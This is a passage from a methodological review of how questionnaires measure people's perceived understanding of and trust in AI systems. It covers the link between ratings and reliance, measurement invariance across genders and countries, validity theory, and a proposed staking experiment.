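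The opposite signs are still evidence for two constructs. If PSP and trust were two noisy measures of the same liking, both would predict correctness in the same direction, since each would improve the other's estimate of that liking. Factor analysis of the questionnaires alone could not have shown this difference in prediction. The main reservation is that the trust scale's items had little in common. Its ω hierarchical, the share of score variance that comes from one general source, was 0.10, compared with 0.71 for PSP.

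The correlation between PSP and trust is also consistent with two distinct constructs. It is 0.558, or about 0.68 after correcting for measurement error with this study's α values (0.874 and 0.780). The corrected correlation's confidence interval, roughly 0.55 to 0.78, falls narrowly within Rönkkö and Cho's "no problem" class for discriminant validity.

The evidence that PSP and SIPA are distinct is much weaker. Their correlation of 0.856 becomes 0.99 after correction. Schuff and colleagues regard the two as overlapping but distinct, partly because 0.856 is lower than the average correlation of 0.889 among the PSP subscales. But the 0.889 comes from the first study, where answers were more consistent and correlations therefore higher. SIPA also added nothing to the prediction of correctness once PSP was in the model, as we would expect if both measured one construct. So PSP, a scale for predictability,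 and SIPA, a scale for transparency, understandability and predictability, appear to measure the same attitude, and trust appears to be a different one.

### Trust and the quality of decisions

The concern that ratings may not match performance is older. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge from photographs whether a meal's fat content exceeded a certain percentage. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. It explained its advice inductively in one half of the session, with four photographs of similar meals, and deductively in the other half, with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

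Participants trusted the AI more with deductive explanations than with inductive ones (3.68 against 3.44 on a 5-point scale), and 65% chose the deductive version as more trustworthy. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with inductive explanations and only 48% with deductive ones. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both kinds (78% and 81%).

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that trust ratings don't predict performance, but the ratings did match reliance. The question had two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. Participants therefore agreed with the AI about 74% of the time with deductive explanations, the version they trusted more, and 68% with inductive ones. Some of that extra agreement was with wrong answers.

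The ratings also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision instead of judging the meal themselves. They trusted the inductive explanations more (3.55 against 3.40) and found them less demanding. The researchers suspect that people who must study an explanation prefer the easier one, while people who can ignore it may take a demanding explanation as a sign of competence. Trust scores from prediction tasks may therefore not apply when people make the decisions themselves.

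This study also appears to separate the two ratings, but the ratio test weakens that evidence. The type of explanation changed trust but had no significant effect on agreement with "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" (p = 0.51). Compared with advice alone, advice with an explanation raised trust by 0.39 points and understanding by 0.17. If both ratings reflected liking, the 0.24-point difference in trust between the two explanation types should therefore come with a difference of only about 0.10 in understanding. If the understanding comparison was about as precise as the trust comparison, its standard error was also about 0.10, so the experiment could not have reliably detected a difference that small. The ratio is rough because only 19 people received advice without explanations.

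Newer evidence supports the gap between ratings and performance. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled experiments with 7,706 participants that compared AI advice with and without explanations. Explanations improved people's decision accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.16). The gain was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no detectable difference. This fits the overall accuracy results from the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where accuracy differed between the two types only when the AI was wrong.

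If explanations cause the correlation in Atf and Lewis's meta-analysis, they raise trust about four times as much as they improve decisions. Schuff and colleagues report that Silva and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap across individuals, with perceived explainability correlating strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy on the task.

### Do trust scores predict whether people follow advice?

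*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) compares a new trust questionnaire with older ones on this question. TAIGHA has five trust items and five distrust items about one piece of advice, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice." The researchers had a language model write 60 candidate items, cut them to 28 with an automated procedure, and kept the ten that at least nine of ten experts considered relevant.

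They then gave 385 people in the UK a description of someone's symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, read advice from an AI, and chose again. The researchers counted switching to the AI's recommendation as reliance. They excluded everyone who had agreed with the AI from the start, since that agreement involves no reliance, and 146 people remained. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also warns against confusing following an AI with happening to share its view.

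| Questionnaire | Correlation with following the advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA trust items | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| TPA | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| TAIGHA distrust items | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 |
| Propensity to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |

Trust scores predict reliance only modestly. The TAIGHA trust items account for about 12% of the variation in who followed the advice, and the TPA for about 6%. McGrath and colleagues explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use an AI, but they measured those intentions with ratings on the same questionnaire.

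Kopka and colleagues conclude that a questionnaire for a specific use predicts behaviour better than a general one. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two trust scores correlate at 0.67, and a test that accounts for this correlation gives p ≈ 0.09 for the difference between 0.35 and 0.24. Participants also filled in the questionnaires after their second choice. Someone who had just followed the advice would naturally agree with "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", so some of the 0.35 may come from people describing what they had done. The TPA items don't mention following advice, so they are less affected by this.

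If distrust were the reverse of trust, the distrust items should predict reliance as well as the trust items do, with a correlation of about −0.35. The observed correlation is −0.19, and the same kind of test gives p ≈ 0.002 for the difference in size. This is evidence for separate trust and distrust scores that doesn't come from a factor analysis. The difference could still be due to wording, because the trust items are closer to a description of the behaviour. It isn't due to a lack of variation, because answers to the distrust items varied more than answers to the trust items.

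Asking about trust before the behaviour would avoid the problem of order. After each problem, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) asked people how much they trusted an AI assistant, then checked whether they accepted its advice on the next problem when they had initially disagreed. Its hypothesis was that people with high trust would accept more advice, including wrong advice, and people with low trust would reject correct advice.

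Different parts of trust may also predict reliance differently. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision before and after talking to a chatbot, and 38% to 44% changed from approval to rejection. Among the dimensions of trust, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted reliance (standardised coefficient 0.21, p = 0.04). The study found no evidence that trust mediated the effects of the chatbot's warmth or of tailoring its answers to the user.

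Pooling can mislead here too. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which reports a fact-checking experiment, found an overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's verdicts. But within the three conditions, which differed in the explanation, the correlations were −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35. Both results can be right only if the conditions differed enormously. Assuming the conditions explained equal shares of the variation in trust and in following the verdicts, that share would have to be at least 55%, far more than explanation formats usually produce. The overall figure is therefore weak support for the idea that people who trust an AI more follow its advice more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same figures but calls the trust ratings "subjective reliance", which gives an attitude the name of a behaviour.

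### Do interpretability scores add anything?

None of these studies tests whether a rating of understanding helps predict reliance once we know someone's trust score. Kopka and colleagues did not include an interpretability questionnaire, and Schuff and colleagues did not measure whether people follow advice.

We can work out what such a study would have to find. Let rₜ and rᵤ be the correlations of trust and understanding with reliance, and r the correlation between the two ratings. Adding understanding to trust then raises the explained share of the variation by

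(rᵤ − rₜ r)² / (1 − r²)

If trust correlates with reliance as in the TAIGHA result above (rₜ = 0.35) and with understanding as in the SIPA result (r = 0.42), an understanding rating that correlated with reliance at 0.15 would explain no variance in reliance beyond what trust explains. At 0.35 it would explain another 5 percentage points, which a sample of about 135 could usually detect. At 0.25 it would explain another 1.3 points, and detecting that would take more than 500 people who initially disagreed with the AI.

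A gain in explained variance wouldn't prove that the ratings measure different constructs. If two measures of the same construct each had a reliability of 0.70 and correlated with reliance at 0.35, adding the second would still explain about 2 percentage points more of the variance in reliance, because combining two noisy measures removes some of the noise. Researchers would have to correct for measurement error before treating the gain as evidence that the constructs differ.

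Which advice people follow is a better test of what understanding contributes. People who trust an AI will follow both its good and its bad advice more often, while understanding it should help them tell the two apart. In the meal experiment, participants followed correct advice more often than wrong advice, by 29 percentage points with deductive explanations and 41 points with inductive ones. They rated their understanding of the AI about the same in both cases.

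## Do the scores mean the same thing in different populations?

Scharowski and colleagues tested the TPA on people in the United States, and Kopka and colleagues tested their health-advice questionnaire on people in the United Kingdom. Researchers who give such a questionnaire to another population usually assume that a score of 5 still reflects the same level of trust. They are assuming measurement invariance, which has four levels.

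### Four levels of invariance

Invariance tests start from the measurement model x = τ + λη + ε. The intercept τ, the loading λ and the error variance θ may each differ between groups. Each stricter level of invariance requires one more of these to be equal across groups.

| Level | What must be equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The general structure of the answers |
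| Metric | Loadings as well | How strongly constructs are related, and how far an experimental change moves each group |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | The groups' averages |
| Strict | Error variances as well | Uncorrected correlations, if the groups also vary equally in the construct |

Suppose an explanation raises trust by one standard deviation among both doctors and patients. If a trust item has a loading of 0.8 for patients and 0.5 for doctors, the patients' average answer rises by 0.8 points and the doctors' by only 0.5. A researcher comparing these averages would wrongly conclude that the explanation raises trust more among patients.

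Unequal intercepts distort averages. Take two groups that trust a system equally and answer seven trust items on a 7-point scale. The loadings are equal, but one group answers 0.4 points higher on three of the items, perhaps because a translator chose milder words for them. The group averages then differ by

3 × 0.4 / 7 = 0.17 points

If scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standardised difference is d = 0.14, even though the groups do not differ in trust. With 1,000 people in each group, the p-value would typically be about 0.001. A larger sample would typically lower the p-value further without correcting the error.

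Unequal error variances can make the correlation between interpretability and trust ratings differ across populations even when the constructs are equally correlated. If the constructs correlate at 0.60 in two countries, but both scores have a reliability of 0.90 in one country and 0.70 in the other, the observed correlations will be 0.54 and 0.42.

### How researchers test for invariance

Researchers fit the same factor model to all groups at once, then add the equality constraints one level at a time. Constraints can't improve χ², so researchers check how much worse the fit becomes. In large samples, a χ² difference test detects even trivial inequalities, so most researchers accept a level if CFI falls by no more than about 0.01 and RMSEA rises by no more than about 0.015.

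In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues applied these limits to a comparison of men and women on the PT-LLM-8, an eight-item questionnaire about the language model a person uses most. The 752 British participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted that model to do things such as give accurate information or keep their data confidential.

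| What is equal for men and women | χ² | df | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor structure | 172.47 | 34 | 0.957 | 0.105 |
| Loadings | 182.46 | 41 | 0.956 | 0.096 |
| Intercepts | 185.49 | 48 | 0.957 | 0.088 |
| Error variances | 200.59 | 56 | 0.955 | 0.083 |

CFI hardly changes, so the questionnaire passes at every level. RMSEA even improves as the model becomes stricter, because it measures misfit per degree of freedom, and the excess of χ² over df stays near 140 while df rises from 34 to 56.

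The first RMSEA, 0.105, is poor, even though the researchers had already let the errors of some pairs of items correlate. They attribute such values to the model's few degrees of freedom. But in their simulation of a correct model, 95% of RMSEA values lay between about 0.05 and 0.08, and their factor analysis of half the sample gave 0.09. One factor therefore probably doesn't explain all the answers. The invariance tests show only that the model fits men and women about equally well, so it could still fit both poorly.

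A scale can also pass the test when some bias remains. If the seven items in the example above have an α of 0.94, like the TPA's trust items, the 0.4-point shift would lower CFI by about 0.02, and the scale would fail. A shift of 0.25 points on the same three items would lower CFI by only about 0.008, so the scale would pass, although the averages would still differ by d = 0.09.

The test can't detect a shift that affects every item in proportion to its loading. If one group answers 0.4 points higher on all seven items, which have equal loadings, only because its members tend to agree with statements, the averages differ by d = 0.33 and the fit doesn't change. The shift appears in the model as a difference in trust, because a real difference in trust would produce the same data.

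### Gender

The evidence for invariance is strongest for gender. Besides the PT-LLM-8, the 22-item trust scale for generative AI in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* met all four levels of gender invariance. Among 1,426 people in China and the United States, CFI changed by less than 0.005 at each step and RMSEA by less than 0.002. Men's and women's trust did not differ significantly, and the comparison is valid because the intercepts were equal.

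The evidence is weaker for the 21-item scale in *Trust in AI*, which Üstün, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) developed with distance-learning students in Türkiye. CFI stayed at 0.944 when they made the loadings equal for men and women. They then constrained the relations between the factors, and finally the error variances, but had no separate step for intercepts. The published table also cannot describe this scale. Two groups answering 21 items provide 462 variances and covariances and 42 averages, so no model of them can have the 916 degrees of freedom listed for the first step.

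Üstün and colleagues compared the averages of 72 women and 46 men, found almost no difference (d = −0.03), and took this as confirmation that the scale has no gender bias. But if women trusted AI less and also tended to choose higher numbers than men on some items at the same level of trust, the two differences could cancel out. With a sample this small, the 95% interval for d also runs from about −0.40 to 0.34, so there could be a moderate difference in either direction.

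### Nationality and language

The results for nationality were less clear-cut on the generative-AI trust scale, whose four factors are affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. The same structure and loadings fitted the 700 Chinese and 726 American participants, but the intercepts were only partly equal. The researchers let the intercepts differ for the items flagged as unequal and kept the others equal, which is known as partial invariance. Comparing the factor averages is then defensible if the unflagged items work alike in both countries. A simple average of all the answers still contains the bias from the flagged items.

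The researchers conclude that the scale is invariant across cultural groups, but only some of the intercepts were equal, which supports a weaker claim. They also sorted people into six trust profiles and report that Chinese participants were more concentrated in the most trusting one. If they built the profiles from simple averages, unequal intercepts could have moved some people from one profile to another. Their account of the other profiles is inconsistent. In their results, they describe Americans as less likely than Chinese participants to be "Uncertain Distrusters", but in their discussion they say Americans were more likely to be in nearly every profile except the most trusting.

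About 4% of participants scored high on both trust and perceived risk. The researchers take this as a sign that trust and distrust can coexist. But people who agree with most statements would have the same profile, because agreement raises the score on all four factors.

It is also unclear whether nationality caused the unequal intercepts. The Americans were older (41.7 years on average, against 31.7 for the Chinese participants), fewer of them were women, and they came from a different online panel. They also varied more on every listed background measure, from age to AI literacy. Any of these differences could affect how people answer.

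Some researchers accept a few unequal items. In *Evaluating if trust and personal information privacy concerns are barriers* (2024), a study of health insurance that uses AI, two of 15 items differed between groups. The researchers point out that each construct had three items, which dilutes the influence of any one. This dilution is limited, because a 0.4-point shift on one of three items still changes the average by 0.13 points, nearly as much as the 0.17 points from the same shift on three of seven.

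Translation is a common source of unequal intercepts, and a good translation procedure doesn't rule them out. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* describes a careful adaptation of the TPA. Two psychologists translated the items independently, a bilingual psychologist translated the agreed version back into English, and ten people checked it for unclear wording. An exploratory analysis of 310 people's answers split the items into groups of seven and five, and a CFA on another 508 people supported this two-factor structure. Scharowski and colleagues found the same split between trust and distrust in American data.

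This is encouraging evidence for the configural level, but the researchers refitted the model only in Chinese, with native Chinese speakers, and did not test invariance against another language. The study therefore can't show whether the loadings or intercepts match those of the English version. Back-translation can reveal a wrong word but not a slight difference in strength. If the Chinese word for "wary" were slightly stronger than the English one, for example, Chinese respondents would agree with the item less than equally wary English respondents. The researchers expect their version to help with cross-cultural comparisons, but to compare averages, someone would first have to give both versions to people who have used the same system.

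### Age, education and AI literacy

Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, compared more kinds of groups in a survey of 1,343 people in seven Western countries who use language models for emotional support. They modelled what leads to trust and whether trust leads to use, and report that privacy affected women's trust more than men's. Trust predicted use among educated and higher-income people, whereas older adults and people of lower socioeconomic status used the models for practical benefits whether or not they trusted them.

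These comparisons of relations depend on equal loadings. If men's answers to the trust items changed less than women's for a given change in trust, the result for privacy could arise even if privacy mattered equally to both. This explanation seems unlikely, because two other trust questionnaires had equal loadings for men and women. The studies of those questionnaires don't report tests for age or education, so they don't show whether loadings are also equal across those groups.

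AI literacy is so strongly associated with trust that invariance matters a great deal. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, trust predicted self-rated literacy with a standardised coefficient of 0.69, after adjustment for age, education and other background variables. On the Chinese-American scale, trust and literacy correlated at 0.59. People may trust AI more as they learn about it, or those who like to choose high numbers may do so when rating both their skills and the AI.

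The items could also mean something different to people who know more about AI. One item in the Chinese survey's measure of instrumental trust is "Generative AI tools have powerful capabilities". A security researcher might strongly agree because she has seen what the tools can do, and distrust them for the same reason. At the same level of trust, she would score higher than a novice on this item, which is a difference in intercepts. The researchers fitted their model to all 479 people in the second wave together and don't report a test comparing people with high and low literacy.

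Scores may be even harder to compare when some respondents have no experience of AI. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of people who had never heard of AI were uncomfortable using it, compared with 50% of those who had heard a lot about it. The first group must have been rating whatever the question made them imagine. If their answers don't have the same factor structure as those of experienced users, the scores lack configural invariance, and adjusting intercepts won't make them comparable.

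### Experts, interpretability items and different systems

Engineers may be less likely than laypeople to agree with interpretability items, even when both feel they understand a model equally well. An invariance test could detect such a difference, but it requires a factor model, and the original papers on the ESS and the System Causability Scale don't contain one.

The closest evidence on interpretability items comes from one PT-LLM-8 item about whether the model will "provide clear explanations about how their responses are generated". Its loading and intercept were equal for British men and women. But the item begins "I trust my primary LLM will", so it measures confidence in future explanations more than a feeling of understanding.

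Üstün and colleagues planned an understandability dimension for the Turkish student scale. Of the 13 experts who reviewed the items, only five considered "I know how AI works" essential and only six "I understand the rationale behind the responses provided by AI", so the researchers dropped both. They dropped the fourth and last understandability item in the factor analysis. This modestly supports treating understanding as separate from trust, but it means the scale can't show whether understanding ratings are comparable between groups.

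The same problem arises when comparing different AI systems. The TPA item on whether a system's actions "will have a harmful or injurious outcome" applies literally to a driverless car, but most people would find it far-fetched for a chatbot that recommends films. Someone who distrusted the two equally would probably agree more readily about the car, so the chatbot would score lower on distrust. Scharowski and colleagues fitted their model separately to videos of chatbots and vehicles and compared the fit, which bears on the configural level. Comparing average scores would also require equal loadings and intercepts.

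Yankouskaya and colleagues recommend the PT-LLM-8 for comparing groups and contexts, but the published invariance tests compare only men and women. Participants rated whichever language model they used most, so the data could also be used to test whether the items work the same way for users of different models. The sample includes only people who used a model often or relied on it.

### What this means for ranking countries

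Ranking countries by trust in AI requires equal intercepts in every country. Researchers can't test for this if a survey has only one question about trust, because they can't separate a country's level of trust from how its people tend to answer survey questions. With several questions, they can test for invariance, but invariance is less likely to hold as more countries are added.

Ratings of how trustworthy scientists are may not be comparable across countries. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) reanalysed a survey in which 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions rated scientists on 12 items, which form four factors. With survey weights, CFI fell from 0.956 to 0.950 when the loadings had to be equal, which is an acceptable drop. It fell to 0.921 when the intercepts also had to be equal, which is too large a drop. RMSEA rose by 0.013 at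 that last step, just inside the usual limit, so the two criteria disagreed. Restricting the analysis to the 24 countries and regions where the four-factor model fitted best did not solve the problem, as equal intercepts still lowered CFI by 0.020.

Yang and Ma then tried a partial-invariance model, but the software could not find a solution. They turned to alignment, which doesn't require any item to work identically everywhere. It starts from the configural model, in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts. It then chooses each country's average and spread on the factor to leave as few differences in loadings and intercepts as possible. The usual penalty for a difference is roughly the square root of its size, so one large difference adds less to the total penalty than several medium ones with the same sum.

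The seven-item example shows how this works. One group answers 0.4 points higher on three items and the same on the other four. For simplicity, assume that all loadings are 1. If the method assumes no difference in trust, three intercepts differ by 0.4, and the penalty is

3 × √0.4 = 1.90

If it assumes that the second group trusts the system more by the average difference, 0.17 points, all seven intercepts differ. Three are too high by 0.23 and four too low by 0.17, so the penalty is

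3 × √0.23 + 4 × √0.17 = 3.09

The alignment method correctly estimates no difference in trust, but this depends on most of the items being comparable. If four of the seven items were shifted, the penalty would be smallest when the second group was assumed to trust the system 0.4 points more, and the bias would be counted as a difference in trust.

For trust in scientists, alignment gave acceptable solutions for only two of the four factors, benevolence and openness. The ranking from the aligned scores correlated at 0.971 with the original ranking, but 62 of the 68 countries changed places, by a median of 3 positions and a maximum of 15. Most of this movement came from dropping the other two factors. When Yang and Ma ranked countries on the same six items without alignment, the ranking differed just as much from the original. Alignment itself then moved 36 countries, by a median of one position.

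In the survey's original analysis, people with populist attitudes towards science rated scientists as less trustworthy, but Yang and Ma found no significant association when they used the aligned scores. The coefficients for the aligned and unaligned six-item scores did not differ significantly, so the choice of qualities again seems to have mattered more than adjusting the intercepts. For AI, this suggests that a ranking based on competence items could differ noticeably from one based on benevolence items, even if every intercept were equal.

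Researchers disagree about how much invariance a country comparison needs. As Yang and Ma summarise the debate, Welzel and colleagues argue that the worry about imperfect equivalence is overstated and that comparisons can be valid without it being perfect. Meuleman and colleagues reply that unequal items can change averages, rankings and correlations in ways that look just like real differences. For rankings of trust in AI, I think the amount of invariance needed depends on how fine the comparison is.

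Suppose 50 countries have true averages with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on a 7-point scale. Neighbouring countries near the middle of the ranking would be about 0.015 points apart, so the 0.17-point bias from the worked example would move a country there about 11 places. Sampling error with 1,000 people per country would typically move it only two or three places, and the usual margin of error covers only sampling error. A country far above or below the rest would hardly move. Such a survey can therefore support the claim that trust is higher in a country near the top of the list than in one near the bottom, but not that it is higher in the 20th-place country than in the 25th.

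Differences in answering habits between countries can also make interpretability and trust look more alike than they are. Suppose that the two ratings correlate at 0.40 within every country, and that people in some countries choose higher numbers on all items. If these habits make the country averages vary half as much as individuals do within a country, the correlation in the pooled data will be

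(0.40 + 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.52

Calculating the correlation within each country and averaging the results removes this effect, just as calculating it within each system removes the effect of pooling good and bad systems.

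## What would a valid measurement require?

A trust questionnaire can work identically in every country and still measure the wrong thing, such as how much people like a system. To rule that out, researchers have to decide what they want to conclude from the scores and then test each assumption behind that conclusion. Validity theory, the part of psychometrics that deals with which conclusions scores can support, helps organise this work.

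### From scores to conclusions

The psychologist Samuel Messick held that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores, not to the test. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises this theory for a different problem, testing how well people use AI. On Messick's view, nobody can validate the TAI once and for all. Its scores might be good enough for choosing between two chatbots but useless for showing that understanding raises trust.

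Messick also named two threats to validity. Construct under-representation means that a test leaves out part of the construct, as the three-item S-TIAS leaves out integrity. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something other than the construct, as a trust score does when it includes items about understanding.

Kane described validation as an argument with several steps. Suppose a manufacturer reads that written explanations raised trust in a circuit-board model, and decides to give them to its inspectors. It is assuming that people's ratings measure their trust (scoring), that results from a few scenarios hold for other predictions (generalisation), that results from online volunteers hold for inspectors at work (extrapolation), and that all this justifies its decision. If the ratings reflect liking instead, the first assumption is false, and a larger sample won't fix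 that.

Borsboom and colleagues instead treat validity as a property of the measuring instrument, one that requires a causal link between the attribute and the scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats the two accounts as complementary, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same ratings. If a rating of understanding reflects only how much people like an explanation, it is not a valid measure of perceived interpretability on Borsboom's account, but on Kane's a company could still validly use it to pick the explanation customers like best. I think a researcher who claims that understanding affects trust needs Borsboom's standard, because the claim is about the attributes rather than their scores.

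AI researchers have begun to apply these ideas to benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of the concept they tested or did not define it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same capability. In some cases, a shared scoring format produced more agreement than a shared concept. Ranking models by accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, gave results closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks.

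Two questionnaires with the same 7-point format may have the same problem. Desai and colleagues had to use existing benchmarks, which don't pair every concept with every format, but researchers who study people's attitudes can collect data on every combination.

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend four steps: define the intended inference, specify the conditions under which it holds, gather evidence on each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. In the study below, the intended inference is that ratings of perceived interpretability and trust reflect two separate attitudes, so researchers can compare how a change in a system affects each.

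### Writing and sorting the items

The items for each construct should leave out the content of the other. For perceived interpretability, this means items about the respondent's own sense of how the system works, with nothing on whether it works well. For trust, it means items about depending on the system, with nothing on why it deserves to be depended on. Each scale needs as many negative items as positive ones, so that a factor for negative wording can't pass for a construct. These are possible items:

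| Perceived interpretability | Trust |
|---|---|
| I know what the system bases its answers on | I would feel comfortable leaving an important decision to the system |
| I could explain to a friend how the system reaches an answer | I would act on the system's answer without checking it |
| I am confused about how the system works | I would worry if something important depended on the system |
| The system's answers seem to come out of nowhere | I would want a second opinion before using the system's answer |

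A scale can measure an attitude without asking about its grounds, just as we can ask whether someone likes a restaurant without asking about the food. So a narrower set of items need not under-represent trust, even though Lee and See count how a system works among the grounds for trust.

Predictability is harder to assign to one scale because it is linked to both understanding and trust. When Schuff and colleagues, in *Perceived System Predictability*, asked 20 people what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, most mentioned predictability without prompting. Trust researchers consider it a basis for trust. I would leave it out of both scales and measure it separately, although this would define understanding more narrowly than many users do.

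Next, the researchers remove the questionnaire names, shuffle the items and have people sort them. The sorters get definitions of perceived interpretability, trust and perceived trustworthiness, and put each item in the matching pile, or in a fourth pile if it fits several definitions or none. A panel of twenty XAI researchers and a panel of twenty ordinary users sort the items separately, and an item stays only if at least 16 people in each panel choose the intended pile. If only 60% of all possible sorters would place an item correctly, it has about a 5% chance of passing one panel. An item that 90% would place correctly has a 96% chance. With panels of ten and a threshold of eight, the 60% item would pass one panel 17% of the time.

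The item pool should include items from the TPA, the TAI, Körber's questionnaire and the ESS, so that researchers write new items only where the existing ones fail.

Users should also restate the remaining items in their own words. When Schuff and colleagues had people do this, some described a neutral opinion but had chosen 5 out of 7, so the researchers labelled all seven options instead of only the ends.

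### Is behaviour a second method or a different construct?

Campbell and Fiske's test requires a second way of measuring each attitude. Researchers could measure understanding by asking people to predict the system's outputs, and trust by observing whether they follow its advice when mistakes cost money.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue against using behaviour to measure trust. They compare two experiments that both claimed to measure trust. Lai and Tan defined it as the share of cases in which people relied on the machine, and found that certain explanations raised it. Cheng and colleagues used a questionnaire and found no effect of the explanations they tested. These results need not conflict, because one is about reliance and the other about trust. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect reliance, so people can trust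 a system without using it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature and found that, on average, the correlation across people between trusting automation and depending on it was quite low.

The argument for measuring behaviour is that it has consequences for participants, whereas they can tick "agree" without thinking. A halo effect on the trust questionnaire will also affect the understanding questionnaire. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people preferred advice from an AI to advice from humans, but neither kind of advice changed their incentivised behaviour. A researcher with only the preference ratings might have expected a change.

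Correct predictions and advice-taking are therefore poor second methods for measuring these attitudes. Schuff and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between perceived predictability and correct prediction. A matrix with a correlation that low would fail Campbell and Fiske's criteria even if the questionnaire measured the feeling of understanding perfectly, because the prediction task measures demonstrated understanding.

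A better second method is to have people stake points on the same tasks. In the first task, participants predict the system's output on a new case and stake between 0 and 10 points on their prediction. In the second, they see a new case and stake points on the system's answer being right before they see it. The first stake reflects how well people feel they understand the system, and the second reflects how much they are willing to risk on it. Demonstrated understanding is scored separately by whether their predictions were correct, and reliance by whether they adopted the system's answer once they saw it.

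The payment rule matters. If people simply won or lost their stake, anyone who thought they had better than even odds would do best to stake all 10 points. A fee of s²/20 points for a stake of s fixes this. Someone who thinks they will win with probability p expects to gain

(2p − 1)s − s²/20

which is highest at s = 10(2p − 1). A person who is 60% sure should stake 2 points, and one who is 90% sure should stake 8.

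Staking is a behaviour, so under Lee and See's definition it is a result of trust rather than trust itself. It comes close to trust as Mayer and colleagues define it, which is a willingness to be vulnerable. Stakes also depend on people's appetite for risk, which the researchers can measure with a third stake on general-knowledge questions. They should interview a subsample and have someone score the interviews without seeing the participants' other answers, in case the stakes measure something else.

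The choice of game also affects what the researchers measure. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants could send up to 100 points to an AI. The points tripled on the way, and the AI decided how many to return. Participants knew that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so the amount sent measured whether they expected it to be generous anyway. Expecting generosity is closer to believing the AI is benevolent than to trusting its diagnosis or loan decision.

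### Crossing explanation quality with accuracy

A valid study needs some systems that people can understand but shouldn't trust, and others that deserve trust but are hard to understand. Researchers can build four versions of each system by combining clear or unclear explanations with 90% or 60% accuracy. All the explanations must be truthful. The unclear ones can give the same information in technical terms and a confusing order.

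The researchers use four versions of the system in each of four subject areas (loan decisions, fake reviews, plant identification and circuit boards) to avoid results that hold only for one. Each participant works with four of the 16 systems, one from each area and one of each version. They study examples with the correct answers, make their predictions, place their stakes, and fill in the questionnaires, with the two scales in random order.

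The ratio test for a single liking works better here as a difference between products, because one of the effects may be close to zero. If both ratings express only liking, the gains from clear explanations (ΔUₑ and ΔTₑ) and from accuracy (ΔUₐ and ΔTₐ) satisfy

ΔUₑ × ΔTₐ − ΔTₑ × ΔUₐ = 0

If clear explanations raise understanding by 0.5 points and trust by 0.1, while accuracy raises understanding by 0.2 and trust by 0.6, the determinant of these effects is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.28. Inaccurate systems provide a stricter test, because a clear explanation that shows people why a model fails should raise understanding and lower trust.

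Participants also have to look at the explanations. In the experiment by Schuff and colleagues, 21.3% of the people who could try the system on their own sentences never did. Researchers should require everyone to open each explanation, and analyse all participants in the groups they were assigned to, whether or not they read carefully.

The researchers then subtract each system's average, and a multilevel CFA estimates two correlations between the understanding and trust factors. The correlation across people is high if those who generally find AI systems clear also generally trust them. The correlation within people is high if a person who finds one system clearer than the other three also trusts it more. A habit of choosing high numbers raises only the correlation across people, and liking one particular system raises only the correlation within people.

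### Two populations and a retest

The researchers should test invariance up to equal intercepts between people with and without training in programming, because the two groups may differ in how readily they agree that they understand a model. If both groups speak the same language, translation can't cause an item to fail. A good next study would add a second language.

Four weeks later, 200 people from each group return, use the same systems on a few new cases and answer the questionnaires again. The researchers have to use the same model versions for the retest, since a provider's update could change the ratings. If the retest correlation in a group is 0.75, its 95% interval with 200 people is about 0.68 to 0.80.

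The second session also helps to remove the effects of mood. Suppose understanding and trust correlate at 0.60 on the same day and both scales have an α of 0.90. The corrected correlation is 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67. Now suppose that understanding in the first session correlates at 0.42 with trust in the second, and that the retest correlations are 0.75 and 0.70. The corrected correlation between sessions is

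0.42 / √(0.75 × 0.70) = 0.58

Moods that raised both ratings on the same day could explain the difference.

### How many people?

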